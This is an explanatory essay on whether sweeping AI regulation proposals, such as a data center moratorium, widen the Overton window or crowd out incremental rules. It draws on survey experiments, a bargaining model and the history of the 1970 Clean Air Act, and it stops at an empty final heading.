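# Do sweeping AI policy proposals widen the Overton window or crowd out incremental rules?

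## The question and how a past case can help answer it

People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence disagree about how much to ask for. Some campaign for a comprehensive law, or for a general pause in AI development, and expect such a large demand to make smaller rules easier to pass. They often describe this as moving the Overton window, the range of policies a politician can back without seeming too extreme to hold office. Others expect a large demand to rouse opponents and use up a rare chance to legislate, so that the small rules fail too. Both are claims about cause and effect in politics, and American legislators have faced the same choice before, over clean air, health insurance, tobacco, banking and climate.

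### A moratorium and an electricity bill

In 2026 much of the dispute was about data centers, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI models. The environmental group Food & Water Watch first called for a national halt to building them in October 2025. Mitch Jones, who runs its policy work, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people had mostly "out of hand dismissed" the idea. Four months after that first call, the mayor of Denver announced a local moratorium, and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont took it as vindication. In a statement, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, he recalled that his own proposal had struck people as "radical, fringe and Luddite" and said it no longer did.

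In March, Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws that met certain conditions. One is that federal officials approve AI products before release. Others concern job losses, the sharing of AI wealth, household electricity bills, climate, union labor and a local veto over new sites. Matthew Daly of the Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber.

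Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, shares many of Sanders's worries but thinks the bill is a mistake. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Purser wrote that tackling so many problems through one unwieldy measure "merely makes it less likely that any of them get addressed". Purser would rather see Congress protect whistleblowers, expand unemployment insurance and fund a body with the power to test the most capable models. Purser finds it difficult to predict whether a moratorium led by progressives would brand AI safety as a left-wing cause or push Republicans to think harder about the subject.

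Meanwhile, a much smaller bill was advancing. On July 1, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that a House committee would soon vote on data center energy legislation, with no moratorium under consideration. The House passed a bill in September with votes from both parties (Merino, 2026, *House passes bill to shield households from data center energy costs*). It would require state regulators to consider making data centers absorb the cost of their electricity, but would not require them to do it (News From The States, 2026, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*).

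The order of events is consistent with the moratorium campaign having helped the electricity bill. It is also consistent with rising power bills having angered voters, and that anger having produced both measures without either affecting the other. A third possibility is that the House would have passed something stronger if nobody had been talking about a ban.

The moratorium act is an example of a sweeping proposal, which would settle most of a problem at once. The electricity bill is an example of a narrow rule, which covers one part of the problem and could pass soon. Preemption is when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. If a state requires AI companies to report safety incidents within three days, and Congress then passes a thirty-day rule that bars states from setting their own, the three-day rule no longer applies. A narrow federal rule can therefore leave companies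 with lighter duties than before, so campaigners may be wrong to count it as a small step forward.

### What the Overton window describes

Joseph Overton was an executive at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. In the mid-1990s he needed to persuade people to support it, which meant explaining what a think tank does if politicians make the laws. His explanation included a cardboard model. According to his colleague Joseph Lehman (2009), Overton ranked the possible policies on an issue from less free to more free, and stood the scale upright so that nobody would mistake it for left and right. At any time, a group of neighboring policies on the scale is politically acceptable and the rest are not.

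Overton died in 2003, and Lehman named the idea after his death. In the center's earliest article on it for general readers, Russell (2006) gives a working test of whether a policy is acceptable, which is whether a politician can support it and still win re-election, or at least leave the party strong for a successor. Russell's example, also Overton's favorite, is schooling in Michigan. In the 1980s, a politician there could propose minor changes to the rules on home schooling but could not seriously contemplate charter schools. Over the following years, charter schools became safe to advocate. The bottom of the window also rose, so proposing new restrictions on home schooling became risky.

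In this account, extreme demands are not what moves the window. Russell's tools are research, teaching and the spread of examples from elsewhere. Lehman holds that policy change follows political change, which follows social change, and that politicians rarely shift the window by themselves. The Mackinac Center says a politician can sometimes move it by endorsing a policy outside it, but attributes most movement to the slow evolution of norms. The use of the window as a tactic came later. The New Republic traces it to training sessions that Lehman ran for other right-leaning think tanks, and to conservative bloggers who took up the term in 2006.

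The Overton window describes which policies are politically safe to support today and which are not. Predicting what happens to a safe policy when somebody campaigns loudly for an unsafe one takes a further theory. Trevor Levin points out in a forum post on AI safety strategy that the model is compatible with a demand that narrows the window. He notes that the metaphor makes this easy to forget, since people trying to open a real window rarely shut it by mistake.

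Education Week (2018) describes the window more loosely, as a moment. The distinction matters because the complaint that sweeping proposals use up the chance to legislate is about a moment, while the hope that they make smaller rules look reasonable is about a range.

The data center story shows some movement in the range of acceptable positions. In August, when Axios published *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), possible Democratic presidential candidates were avoiding the question of a pause, as people do near the edge of a window. In November, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, a group of House members and members-elect publicly called for the data center moratorium. The group included the top Democrat on the Rules Committee and a member in line to chair a spending subcommittee, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium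 on buildup of new data centers* (2026). This is evidence that the moratorium had become safer to support, at least for some Democrats, but it is not evidence about the electricity bill.

### Four claims that people run together

"Sweeping proposals help" and "sweeping proposals hurt" are both too vague to test. Together they cover four separate claims about different people doing different things.

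One is the contrast effect, in which a moderate option looks more reasonable beside a more extreme one. For example, a legislator who would have resisted new duties for data centers finds them mild compared with a ban. Researchers can test this claim about perception with survey experiments. The contrast effect is easy to confuse with a threat. *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) reports that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles energy, said the industry needed guardrails or construction should halt. That statement could work if the industry believed that refusing guardrails might bring something worse, even if the guardrails looked no milder to anyone. Threats belong to the theory of bargaining, and this one works only if a halt could plausibly happen.

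A second claim is that sweeping proposals provoke opposition. They alarm people who would have ignored a narrow rule, and once those people have organized and raised money, they fight the narrow rule as well, often because they see it as the first step towards the ban. In Levin's quieter version, busy officials come to associate everyone on that side with unreasonable ideas. Evidence of provocation is hard to interpret. Jones told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money the industry was putting into the 2026 elections was among the best evidence of his campaign's momentum. He may be right, but provocation would also lead newly alarmed opponents to spend heavily.

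In holding out, the damage comes from the sweeping proposal's own supporters, who refuse an achievable measure in the hope of winning a stronger one later. How much this hurts them depends on the status quo policy, the one that stays in force if a new proposal fails. While there is no federal limit on building data centers, companies keep building for as long as supporters refuse. The moratorium act would reverse the position. With a ban in force, companies would need a new law, and supporters of regulation could wait. But this helps only after the ban has passed. Skibell (2026) reported in *Meet the progressive Democrat bucking data center moratoriums* that April Berg, a progressive legislator in Washington state, has urged colleagues to avoid moratoriums and write regulations instead.

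The last claim is that passing a narrow rule reduces the pressure for anything more, because legislators say they have dealt with the matter and some of the campaign's supporters are satisfied. Sanders's February statement put land, water and electricity costs ahead of job losses and the loss of human control over AI. If a narrow rule did hold down household power bills, the moratorium would lose one of its most popular arguments, and the people worried about control would lose allies. The rival view is that a first law makes later and stronger laws easier to pass, because it creates an office and trained staff that Congress can expand instead of having to start from nothing. Many AI safety advocates have pursued small measures partly for lack of better options. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), the Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei writes that measures such as transparency laws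 "felt like all that was possible".

One measure crowds out another when its presence or passage lowers the other's chance of passing, and this can happen in either direction. A sweeping proposal can crowd out a narrow rule through provocation or holding out, and a narrow rule can crowd out a sweeping one through a loss of pressure. All four claims can also be true of the same fight. A ban might make the electricity bill look mild to undecided legislators and also double the budget of the lobby against that bill. The question would then be which effect was larger.

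### Five questions for a past case

A past fight can help to separate these effects if one puts the same questions to it each time:

1. What did the sweeping proposal contain?
2. What narrower measure was available at the time?
3. What did legislators enact, and when?
4. Did parts of the sweeping proposal come back later?
5. What do historians think would have happened without it?

The second question does the most to prevent wrong conclusions, because a proposal can't crowd out a measure that had no prospect of passing. "Available" therefore has to mean something like a bill with a committee majority, or an offer from the other side that its backers would have stood by. A sensible policy that someone might have proposed does not count. The date in the third question matters because a stronger law in ten years may be worth less than a weak one now, depending on how much harm occurs in the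 meantime. The fourth question is needed because some proposals fail but supply the text of later laws, and a short follow-up would record those as defeats.

The fifth question is the one people most want answered, and it is the hardest. Each fight happened only once, so we can't see how it would have gone without the sweeping proposal. Sweeping proposals also tend to appear when the public is already angry, and public anger helps pass narrow rules too, so sweeping proposals and narrow rules will often appear together even if neither helps the other. Comparing places would help, but imperfectly. By March 2026 about a dozen states were considering pauses on data centers, and one could compare their later laws with those of the other states. But the states considering a pause probably had more data centers, or angrier residents, to begin with.

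Timing is weak evidence of cause because legislators look ahead. A committee may draft a modest bill because it expects a radical one next year, so the effect can come first. Participants' accounts are biased too, since campaigners credit their own boldness and the people who negotiated the compromise credit their patience. Holly Elmore, an organizer of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, argues in *Overton window shift amnesia* that once opinion has moved, most people forget that they ever thought otherwise. If Elmore is right, interviews decades later are a poor guide to what once seemed politically impossible. Better evidence comes from records made before anyone knew the outcome, such as vote counts, rejected drafts, and letters turning down a deal.

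The past cases people cite are also a biased sample. A landmark law is, more or less by definition, a sweeping proposal that passed, so anyone who studies only landmark laws will find a bold demand behind every one, even if 99 in 100 bold demands fail. Few historians study the proposals that die in committee. Few study quiet successes either, such as Levin's example of the American farm lobby, which he thinks won its very large subsidies through gradual steps and friendly relations with everyone. The bias sometimes favors incrementalism instead, because people retell a refused compromise that was followed by years of inaction as a cautionary tale, but tend to remember a refusal that paid off simply as a victory.

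Levin would prefer systematic studies to case studies because each side can always produce another example. Including fights that ended in defeat as well as those that produced laws reduces the selection bias but doesn't remove it, since even the defeats are famous ones. A documented case can establish that provocation or holding out happened, and by what steps, but a handful of famous American fights can't establish how often either happens.

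## What experiments and bargaining models show

Experiments can provide a comparison that past cases lack. Researchers show a moderate policy alone to some people and beside an extreme one to others, then compare their answers. Because people are assigned to the groups at random, public anger can't explain the difference. But the participants are mostly members of the public who have read a page of text, whereas legislators bargain with each other. Researchers study that bargaining with mathematical models, in which they assume what each politician wants and work out what each would do.

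### Does an extreme option help a moderate one?

The experiments closest to the debate about bills appeared in 2017. In six surveys, Americans ranked policies on an issue. All of them saw a moderate liberal option and a moderate conservative one, and some also saw a more extreme option on one side. Those who saw the extreme option considered the moderate policy on that side more centrist and supported it more. Respondents' own positions on the issue did not measurably change. Only their view of where the moderate policy stood had shifted, which is a pure contrast effect.

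The size of the effect differed between samples. Respondents from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, leaned liberal. Their politics may explain the difference, or they may have read more carefully. Respondents compared the policies on a screen, with nobody campaigning against any of the policies.

Most later experiments are about organizations. The radical flank effect is the effect, good or bad, that a movement's radical members have on support for its moderate members. A group can be radical in what it demands or in the tactics it uses, and earlier researchers had mostly treated the two together. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, separated them in two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. The distinction matters here because a sweeping AI bill can be radical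 in what it demands, but introducing a bill is a very conventional tactic.

In the larger experiment, 1,656 people read about an invented climate group. Half read that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and the other half that it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Within each half, some read that its activists held marches and teach-ins, while others read that they damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated that group.

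On average, people rated their support for the moderate group at 73.2 out of 100 after reading about the violent activists and 69.3 after reading about the peaceful ones. That difference is about 0.14 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers spread. By convention, an effect of 0.2 on this scale, called Cohen's d, is small and 0.5 is medium. The effect was about the same size in the other experiment, which used animal rights groups. It did not differ by party.

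The radical agenda had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment, even though participants recognized it as more radical. They rated the other group's agenda at 66 out of 100 for radicalness when it called for the one-year ban, and at 40 when it called for the slow phase-out. They also gave that group much less support when it called for the ban, so a sweeping demand may reduce support for the group that makes it even if it doesn't hurt other groups.

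Sanders's moratorium act resembles the condition in which the other group had a radical agenda but used peaceful tactics. In that condition, the moderate climate group scored 70.2, against 68.4 when the other group was moderate in every way. In the animal rights experiment, the figures were 5.12 and 4.90 on a seven-point scale. Both differences are in the direction of a contrast effect but are small enough to be chance. The experiments therefore do not rule out a slight benefit from radical demands, but they are not good evidence of one.

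An extreme policy helped in the 2017 surveys, but an extreme agenda did little here. Simpson and colleagues suspect that actions influence the public more than agendas, which people may discount as self-presentation. Another possible reason is that respondents in the 2017 surveys compared several policies on one issue, which are easy to place on one scale. The moderate climate group in the later experiment mainly educated the public, lobbied and trained local people, and it had no timetable of its own that could look mild next to a one-year ban. If this is right, a data center moratorium should help a milder rule about data centers more than it helps a whistleblower law. That is a guess, since the experiments don't establish it.

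Both sets of results may also overstate the contrast effect, because participants read about the radical and moderate options within minutes of each other. Simpson and colleagues warn that with more time in between, people might instead judge the moderates by their association with the radicals. They add that a movement's opponents may persuade the public that its two wings are the same. Nobody tried to do this in their experiments, but lobbyists against the electricity bill have a strong incentive to.

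Later attempts to measure the radical flank effect produced mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) gave 485 British participants a fake newspaper article about two groups protesting against a university's cut in sustainable catering. When the second group was violent, support for the peaceful one was half a standard deviation higher (d = 0.50). In the American version, with 455 participants and a dispute over fracking, the gain was 0.16 and not statistically significant. There the contrast mainly hurt the violent group, which got less support when paired with a peaceful group than with another violent one. Dasch and colleagues defined the radical group by its methods, so neither experiment tests the effect of radical demands.

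Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and found almost no effect (d = 0.03). A sample of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.50 but would usually miss one of 0.14. The replication is some evidence against the large effect in the British experiment, at least for Americans, but provides very little evidence about the smaller effect that Simpson and colleagues found.

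How moderates respond to radicals can also affect the result. In an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, the presence of radicals increased support for a moderate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions instead of endorsing them. A moderate campaign that praises a moratorium proposal might therefore not benefit from it.

### A real campaign on a motorway

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab, a research group, knew about the protest in advance and surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after it. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the results in a journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024).

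The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth, a conventional environmental organization, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most also tended to increase their support for Friends of the Earth the most. But greater awareness was not linked to more support for climate policies. That association was slightly negative and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19).

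People were not randomly assigned to hear about the blockade, and a United Nations climate conference, COP27, took place at the same time. Someone who followed the news closely that fortnight would have learned more about Just Stop Oil and seen more about climate change in general. Social Change Lab replies that if general climate news explained the result, growing awareness of the group should have gone along with growing support for climate policies, which it did not. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because a person's interest in environmental organizations can rise without any change in their views on policy.

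The second finding matters more to a campaigner than the first, because legislators deciding on a rule care how the public feels about it, and warmth towards Friends of the Earth helps little if it doesn't turn into support for that rule. Social Change Lab also saw signs of polarization. Awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with lower policy support among people who felt little in common with Friends of the Earth, and with higher support among those who felt a lot in common. The pattern was clear in overall levels of awareness but not in the changes over the two weeks.

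### When radical tactics backfire

Other research, in contrast to the flank experiments, examines how extreme protest affects its own cause. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to Trump and opposition to abortion. The dilemma is that actions such as blocking highways may win attention, but they lose support. People supported a movement less when it used such tactics, and in five of the six experiments they also supported its central cause less.

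*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes the largest experiment in this literature, with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. Extreme actions reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the more extreme the action, the larger the loss. They did not increase support for the moderate climate group.

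Other researchers have found that extreme tactics turn the public against the activists but not against their goals. Joly, at the Free University of Berlin, found that the public disliked obstructive climate protests but did not significantly change its view of the protesters' goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports the same pattern in studies of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. Researchers agree that extreme tactics make activists unpopular, but disagree on whether they also reduce support for the policy.

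These experiments all vary how people protest, not how much a bill asks for. They are good evidence about what might happen to AI regulation if its supporters started to vandalize data centers, but only weak evidence about the effect of a senator's moratorium act. Citing the activist's dilemma against sweeping bills assumes that readers react to a large demand as they do to violent protest, and the experiment that varied both demands and tactics gives little support to that assumption.

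### Can a small measure weaken support for a large one?

There is better evidence for crowding out in the opposite direction, with modest policies reducing support for ambitious ones. Six experiments published in 2019 compared a carbon tax with a green-energy default, which enrolls electricity customers in renewable power unless they opt out. The default costs people almost nothing but cuts emissions much less than the tax. In the first experiment, with 201 participants, 70% would have introduced the tax when it was the only option, compared with 55% when the default was also available, even though they could choose both.

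The size of the fall varied a great deal. In a repeat with 800 participants, the figure fell from 72% to 63%, and when the description emphasized the cost of the tax, it fell from 46% to 38%. Neither fall was statistically significant on its own. Pooling all the climate experiments gives d = 0.30, about twice the contrast effect that Simpson and colleagues found.

A further experiment tested whether people simply dislike enacting two policies at once by pairing the tax with a default in another field, automatic enrollment in a pension. Support for the tax stayed at 44%, whereas the green-energy default cut it from 45% to 26%. The default therefore reduced support for the tax only when both addressed the same problem. Another experiment involved 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy. Their support for the tax was 76% when they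 considered it first and 59% when they considered the default first.

A less noticed part of these experiments tests whether sweeping proposals hurt or help narrow rules. Support for the green-energy default was about 86% whether people considered the carbon tax before it, after it or alongside it, so the tax neither reduced support for the default nor raised it by contrast. Because support was already so high, it had little room to rise, and the finding that the tax did no harm is therefore firmer than the finding that it gave no benefit.

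The last experiment tested ways to prevent the loss of support for the tax. Participants had tended to rate the default as at least as effective as the tax, when it is far less effective. When they read how little the default would achieve, support for the tax recovered from 60% to 72%, about where it stood when people considered the tax first. Support for the default barely moved, from 82% to 79%. Telling people that the tax revenue could reduce other taxes worked equally well. This is encouraging for advocates of a narrow rule, who can apparently admit that its effect is small without losing much support for it. But a politician who has just passed a narrow rule will usually want to call it a solution.

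A 2025 study in Australia and Iran looked for the loss and did not find it. The effect may depend on the country or on how novel the small measure seems, so it would be unwise to treat 15 points as a constant of public opinion.

So far "sweeping" has meant severe, but a proposal can also be sweeping because it covers many subjects. The evidence on public support is more favorable to proposals of this second kind. In an American experiment with 2,521 respondents, climate packages that also contained social and economic measures, such as a higher minimum wage or a job guarantee, won more support than climate measures alone. This conflicts with Purser's argument about the moratorium act only if public approval decides whether a broad bill passes. Purser's argument was about Congress, where every added subject also brings another committee and another set of opponents.

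One experiment on crowding out concerns AI directly. Critics have long argued that talk of human extinction from AI distracts from harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three surveys in 2024 with 10,800 American and British participants. Some read five headlines about AI catastrophe, others read headlines about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none.

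The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. The only result that supported the critics came from the second survey, where the headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant effect. The effect did not appear in the third survey, which was the largest.

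This is good evidence that the two worries don't compete in the public's mind. But respondents can give every harm on the list a high rating, while a congressional committee has a limited number of hearing days. Hearings on catastrophe could therefore crowd out hearings on bias even if nobody became less concerned about bias.

### From survey answers to votes

All of these results leave a gap between public opinion and legislators' votes. A survey measures whether a policy seems reasonable to people who have just heard of it. A legislator usually already knows what the bill would do, and wants to know who will spend money against her if she votes for it and whether a better deal will be available next year. A four-point shift in average public support may not change a single legislator's vote. Public surveys also don't measure any extra lobbying that a sweeping proposal provokes.

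Of the participants in these experiments, the policy school graduates most resemble real officials, and they behaved much like everyone else. Their choices were hypothetical, however, and they faced no opponents or constituents. The small measure reduced their support for the large one, but we don't know whether it would have made them less willing to fight for it.

Evidence from real decisions is scarcer. Grandy and Hiatt studied opposition to American hydroelectric facilities between 1987 and 2019. They found that a radical flank hurt the business where regulators had wide discretion but helped it where they had little. This may be because officials need some freedom to act before they can reward moderates. Legislators have plenty of formal freedom, although a party leader or a threatened veto can remove most of it. The study covers permits for single facilities, so it doesn't show how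 far the findings apply to statutes.

### A model of taking a partial reform or waiting

Legislators and campaigners decide whether to hold out with the next election in mind, and surveys of the public cannot test that decision. *Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2016) models this choice. Policies are points on a line, and each politician has a favorite point. A politician's loss from any other policy is the square of its distance from that point, so a policy twice as far away is four times as bad.

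One politician writes a proposal, and another, the veto player, accepts or rejects it. The veto player could be the median legislator, the senator whose vote completes a supermajority, or a president. If the veto player rejects the proposal, the status quo stays in force. After an election that may replace either politician, there is a second round of the same game. The policy in force at the end of the first round becomes the status quo in the second.

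Buisseret and Bernhardt's argument depends on what a veto player will accept. They first assume that she considers only the present, so she accepts any policy at least as close to her favorite point as the status quo is. The proposer can therefore move policy past her favorite point until it is as far away on the other side. If her favorite point is r and the status quo is s, the limit is 2r − s. The more she dislikes the status quo, the further the proposer can go.

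In this example, lower numbers mean stronger regulation. The status quo is 1, and the veto player is a centrist who prefers 0. The proposer is a radical who wants −10. She can get 2 × 0 − 1 = −1 now, because the centrist will accept a policy that is no further from 0 than the status quo.

Suppose the radical waits, and the election gives the veto to a progressive whose favorite point is −3. The status quo is still at 1, four points from the progressive's favorite, so the radical can move policy as far as 2 × (−3) − 1 = −7. If the radical has already taken −1, policy is only two points from the progressive's favorite, and the progressive will reject anything beyond 2 × (−3) + 1 = −5. The early reform therefore reduces how far the radical can move policy by two points.

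Now suppose the election gives the veto to a conservative whose favorite point is 3. He rejects any move towards stronger regulation, so the radical is stuck with the policy in force, which is 1 if she waited and −1 if she took the early reform. In this case she is better off taking it.

The proposer may change too. A reactionary proposer who wants 10 and faces the conservative can push policy the other way, and he can push it further if the radical has already moved it. The rule gives the result for each combination:

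| After the election | Radical waited (status quo 1) | Reform passed (status quo −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Radical proposer, progressive veto player | −7 | −5 |
| Radical proposer, conservative veto player | 1 | −1 |
| Reactionary proposer, conservative veto player | 5 | 7 |
| Reactionary proposer, progressive veto player | 1 | −1 |

The third row resembles provocation. A reform that goes further than the conservative likes makes him willing to accept a harsher reversal, and the final policy is worse for the radical than if she had done nothing.

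If the radical is sure to write the next bill and cares only about policy after the election, whether she should wait depends on how likely the next veto player is to be the progressive rather than the conservative. If p is the probability of the progressive, her expected loss from waiting is 9p + 121(1 − p), where 9 and 121 are the squared distances from her favorite point to −7 and 1. Her expected loss from reform now is 25p + 81(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 5/7, so she should wait only if she is at least 71% sure of a progressive. If she cares as much about policy before the election as after it, she should take the reform even if the next veto player is certain to be the progressive.

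Refusing a partial law makes sense only if there is a good chance that a friendlier veto player will take over soon, and if the campaigner thinks the harm done in the meantime is fairly unimportant. Expecting public opinion to improve eventually isn't enough. This condition is demanding, and it can be used to judge decisions to hold out without knowing how they ended.

The same arithmetic explains why an opponent of reform may offer some. In this case, the reactionary is in charge before the election, the centrist still holds the veto, and the reactionary expects the radical to replace him. If he does nothing and the progressive arrives, policy goes to −7, which is 17 steps from what he wants. If he concedes −1 first, it goes only to −5. Under the same assumptions as before, conceding is better for him once the chance of a progressive passes about 38%. At 80%, the radical would leave the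 status quo alone, while the reactionary would reform it. Buisseret and Bernhardt prove that this reversal occurs generally when a radical and a progressive are likely to take power and the politicians care enough about the future.

They illustrate it with British history. In 1867 a Conservative government extended the vote to working-class men. One historian they cite thinks this postponed further reform for nearly 20 years. In 1958 another Conservative government let people join as members for life in the House of Lords, which was then mostly hereditary. Labour opposed the change, and its leader, Hugh Gaitskell, complained that it gave the chamber a "cloak of respectability".

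In 1969, a Labour government tried to reform the House of Lords. Michael Foot and other left-wing Labour members, who wanted to abolish the Lords, helped defeat the plan because they feared that a reformed chamber would last longer. The chamber survived anyway. Buisseret and Bernhardt chose these stories to illustrate the model, so the stories show that politicians do reason this way, but not that the reasoning is usually correct.

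The result changes if the veto player also looks ahead. Suppose the centrist cares only about policy after the election and gives the progressive an 80% chance of winning. If she rejects an offer, she faces an 80% chance of −7, an outcome she would hate. She would therefore accept −6 immediately, and the radical would gladly propose it, since the radical prefers a certain −6 to a gamble between −7 and 1. Pallone's warning to the data center industry was a similar threat, but in the model, talking about the worse outcome has no additional effect.

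Proposals that don't pass have no effect in this model. A rejected bill leaves the status quo policy where it was, and the second round begins as if the bill had never existed. The model therefore can't show whether a doomed moratorium act widens the Overton window or mobilizes the opposition. It does bear on holding out, and on whether narrow rules crowd out sweeping ones. Even on these questions, a first law can't strengthen or weaken either side for the next fight, because Buisseret and Bernhardt assume that today's policy has no influence on who holds power later. Yet they cite a renewable energy coalition that opposed the 2009 climate bill and feared that its passage would leave the public thinking the problem was solved.

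The model also places all policies on a single line, so a small reform is a weaker version of the large one and reduces demand for it because both address the same complaint. Many narrow AI rules do not fit this assumption. A duty to report incidents and a requirement for official approval before release are different kinds of rule, and a senator who is satisfied with the first may be just as unhappy as before about the lack of the second. A weak approval requirement would fit the model, so there would be a better case for refusing it and waiting for a strong one, provided that a friendlier veto player really was on the way.

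## The US Clean Air Act of 1970

In March 1970 Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine introduced a bill that would have slightly expanded federal powers over air pollution. In September the Senate voted 73 to 0 for a much stronger bill, also Muskie's, which required carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by 90% by the middle of the decade, though nobody had yet shown that they could. The bargaining model in the previous section treats each politician's favorite policy as fixed, so it can't explain how Muskie moved so far in six months.

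### The weak laws before 1970

In 1955 Congress began paying for research on air pollution, but it left control to states and cities. The Clean Air Act of 1963 gave states more money for their own programs. It also let the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) publish findings, called criteria, on how much of a pollutant does harm, but states could ignore them. HEW could intervene where a state failed to act, though a city that wanted its help needed the governor's approval.

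In 1965 Congress told the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) to set "practicable" limits for new cars. HEW applied California's limits for 1967 models to 1968 models nationwide. Carmakers put up little resistance because they preferred one federal rule to fifty different state rules, according to *Protecting the Environment* (1981), a history by the federal Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations.

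President Johnson asked for more in 1967, including national emission limits for major industries. Muskie, who chaired the Senate subcommittee on air and water pollution, thought the states should set such limits. The chairman of the full committee came from West Virginia, a coal state. Congress dropped the national limits and passed the Air Quality Act, under which HEW mapped air quality regions and the states set and enforced their own standards. The Senate vote was 88 to 0, according to the Congressional Record.

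By early 1970 only 21 states had submitted plans under the 1967 act, and HEW had approved none of them, so the act could not be enforced. The limits for cars covered carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) but not nitrogen oxides. *Ralph Nader Offers Stringent Antismog Proposals* (Brown, 1970) reproduced a letter in which Nader, a consumer advocate, told Muskie that the 1967 act had not yet reduced emissions from a single smokestack.

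### How the bids rose

Meanwhile, the public had become alarmed about pollution. In a national poll in May 1969, 1% of Americans named it as one of the country's most important domestic problems, and two years later 25% did. President Nixon disliked adding regulation, but Muskie was his likely opponent in the 1972 election and already had a reputation for fighting pollution. *The Making of the Clean Air Act* (Daniels, Follett and Davis, 2020) uses White House memos, committee transcripts and interviews to reconstruct how the two men and their allies tried to outdo each other's proposals.

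| Date in 1970 | Who made the bid | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| February | Nixon | National air quality standards, federal emission limits for industry, and large cuts in car pollution by 1980 |
| March | Muskie | A modest extension of the 1967 system |
| June | House of Representatives | Nixon's plan with a faster timetable for setting standards |
| September | Senate | The car cuts by 1975, standards based on health alone, and a right for citizens to sue |
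| December | Both chambers | Almost all of the Senate's version |

Nixon's first proposal therefore went further than Muskie's. On April 22, nearly one in ten Americans took part in Earth Day, a set of rallies and teach-ins that Senator Gaylord Nelson had planned. Congress closed for the day because so many members were out giving speeches.

In May, a group of students and young lawyers working for Nader published a book called *Vanishing Air*. They called the 1967 act disastrous, blamed Muskie for it, and suggested that he consider giving up his chairmanship. The attack angered some of Nader's friends. Hathaway (1970) defended Muskie in *Representative Hechler Hits Unjustified Criticism of Dedicated Legislator* and quoted Ken Hechler, another admirer of Nader in the House. Hechler complained that the book's author, John Esposito, had ignored eighteen phone calls asking him to give his evidence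 to Congress.

The House passed its bill 374 to 1, according to the Natural Resources Council of Maine. Some members had tried to add a 1975 deadline for cars but narrowly lost. Two weeks later, Nader wrote his letter to Muskie, demanding a national timetable and an end to the requirement that limits be economically and technologically feasible.

Muskie's subcommittee spent the summer rewriting his bill behind closed doors. Senator Thomas Eagleton, a Missouri Democrat, pressed for fixed deadlines throughout. He didn't expect industry to meet all of them and told colleagues Congress might amend the law within a few years, but he thought the work would never get done without them. Howard Baker, a Tennessee Republican, was confident that American engineers could solve the problem if the law made them. Muskie argued that the standards should depend only on what people's health required. Lawyers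 later called this approach technology forcing, meaning setting a target beyond what existing technology can achieve so that companies have to invent something better.

The senators knew they were guessing about whether carmakers could meet the 1975 deadline. In an article that the Congressional Record (1970) reprinted after the vote, John Sherman Cooper, the committee's senior Republican, said he didn't suppose anyone knew, and that the carmakers could always come back to Congress if they couldn't meet it. During the debate, Senator Robert Griffin of Michigan asked whether the committee had held hearings on the deadline, and Muskie admitted that it had not. Time (1970) reported that Griffin, a firm supporter of the car industry, protested only mildly and then voted for the bill.

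House and Senate negotiators then had to agree on one text. The White House preferred the House version, but Nixon's adviser John Whitaker warned that publicly opposing the Senate bill would make the administration look soft on pollution. Officials instead worked privately through the House negotiators, who proposed letting the government extend the car deadline without limit. Muskie's staff drafted compromises that would have given carmakers one more year than the Senate had allowed, and some senators were willing to accept them. Muskie said he would rather let the bill die. The other senators backed him, and the House side gave way.

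This was a clear case of holding out, and it worked. The account comes mainly from Muskie's staff director, Leon Billings, who had reason to admire Muskie's firmness, but the final text does contain the Senate's deadline. The threat was risky because the existing law was about to expire, so failure would not simply have left the 1967 system in place, and some White House aides were content to lose the bill. Muskie could refuse because the House negotiators expected voters to blame them if there was no law. Both chambers approved the agreed text in December, and Nixon signed it on December 31.

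### Speculative augmentation

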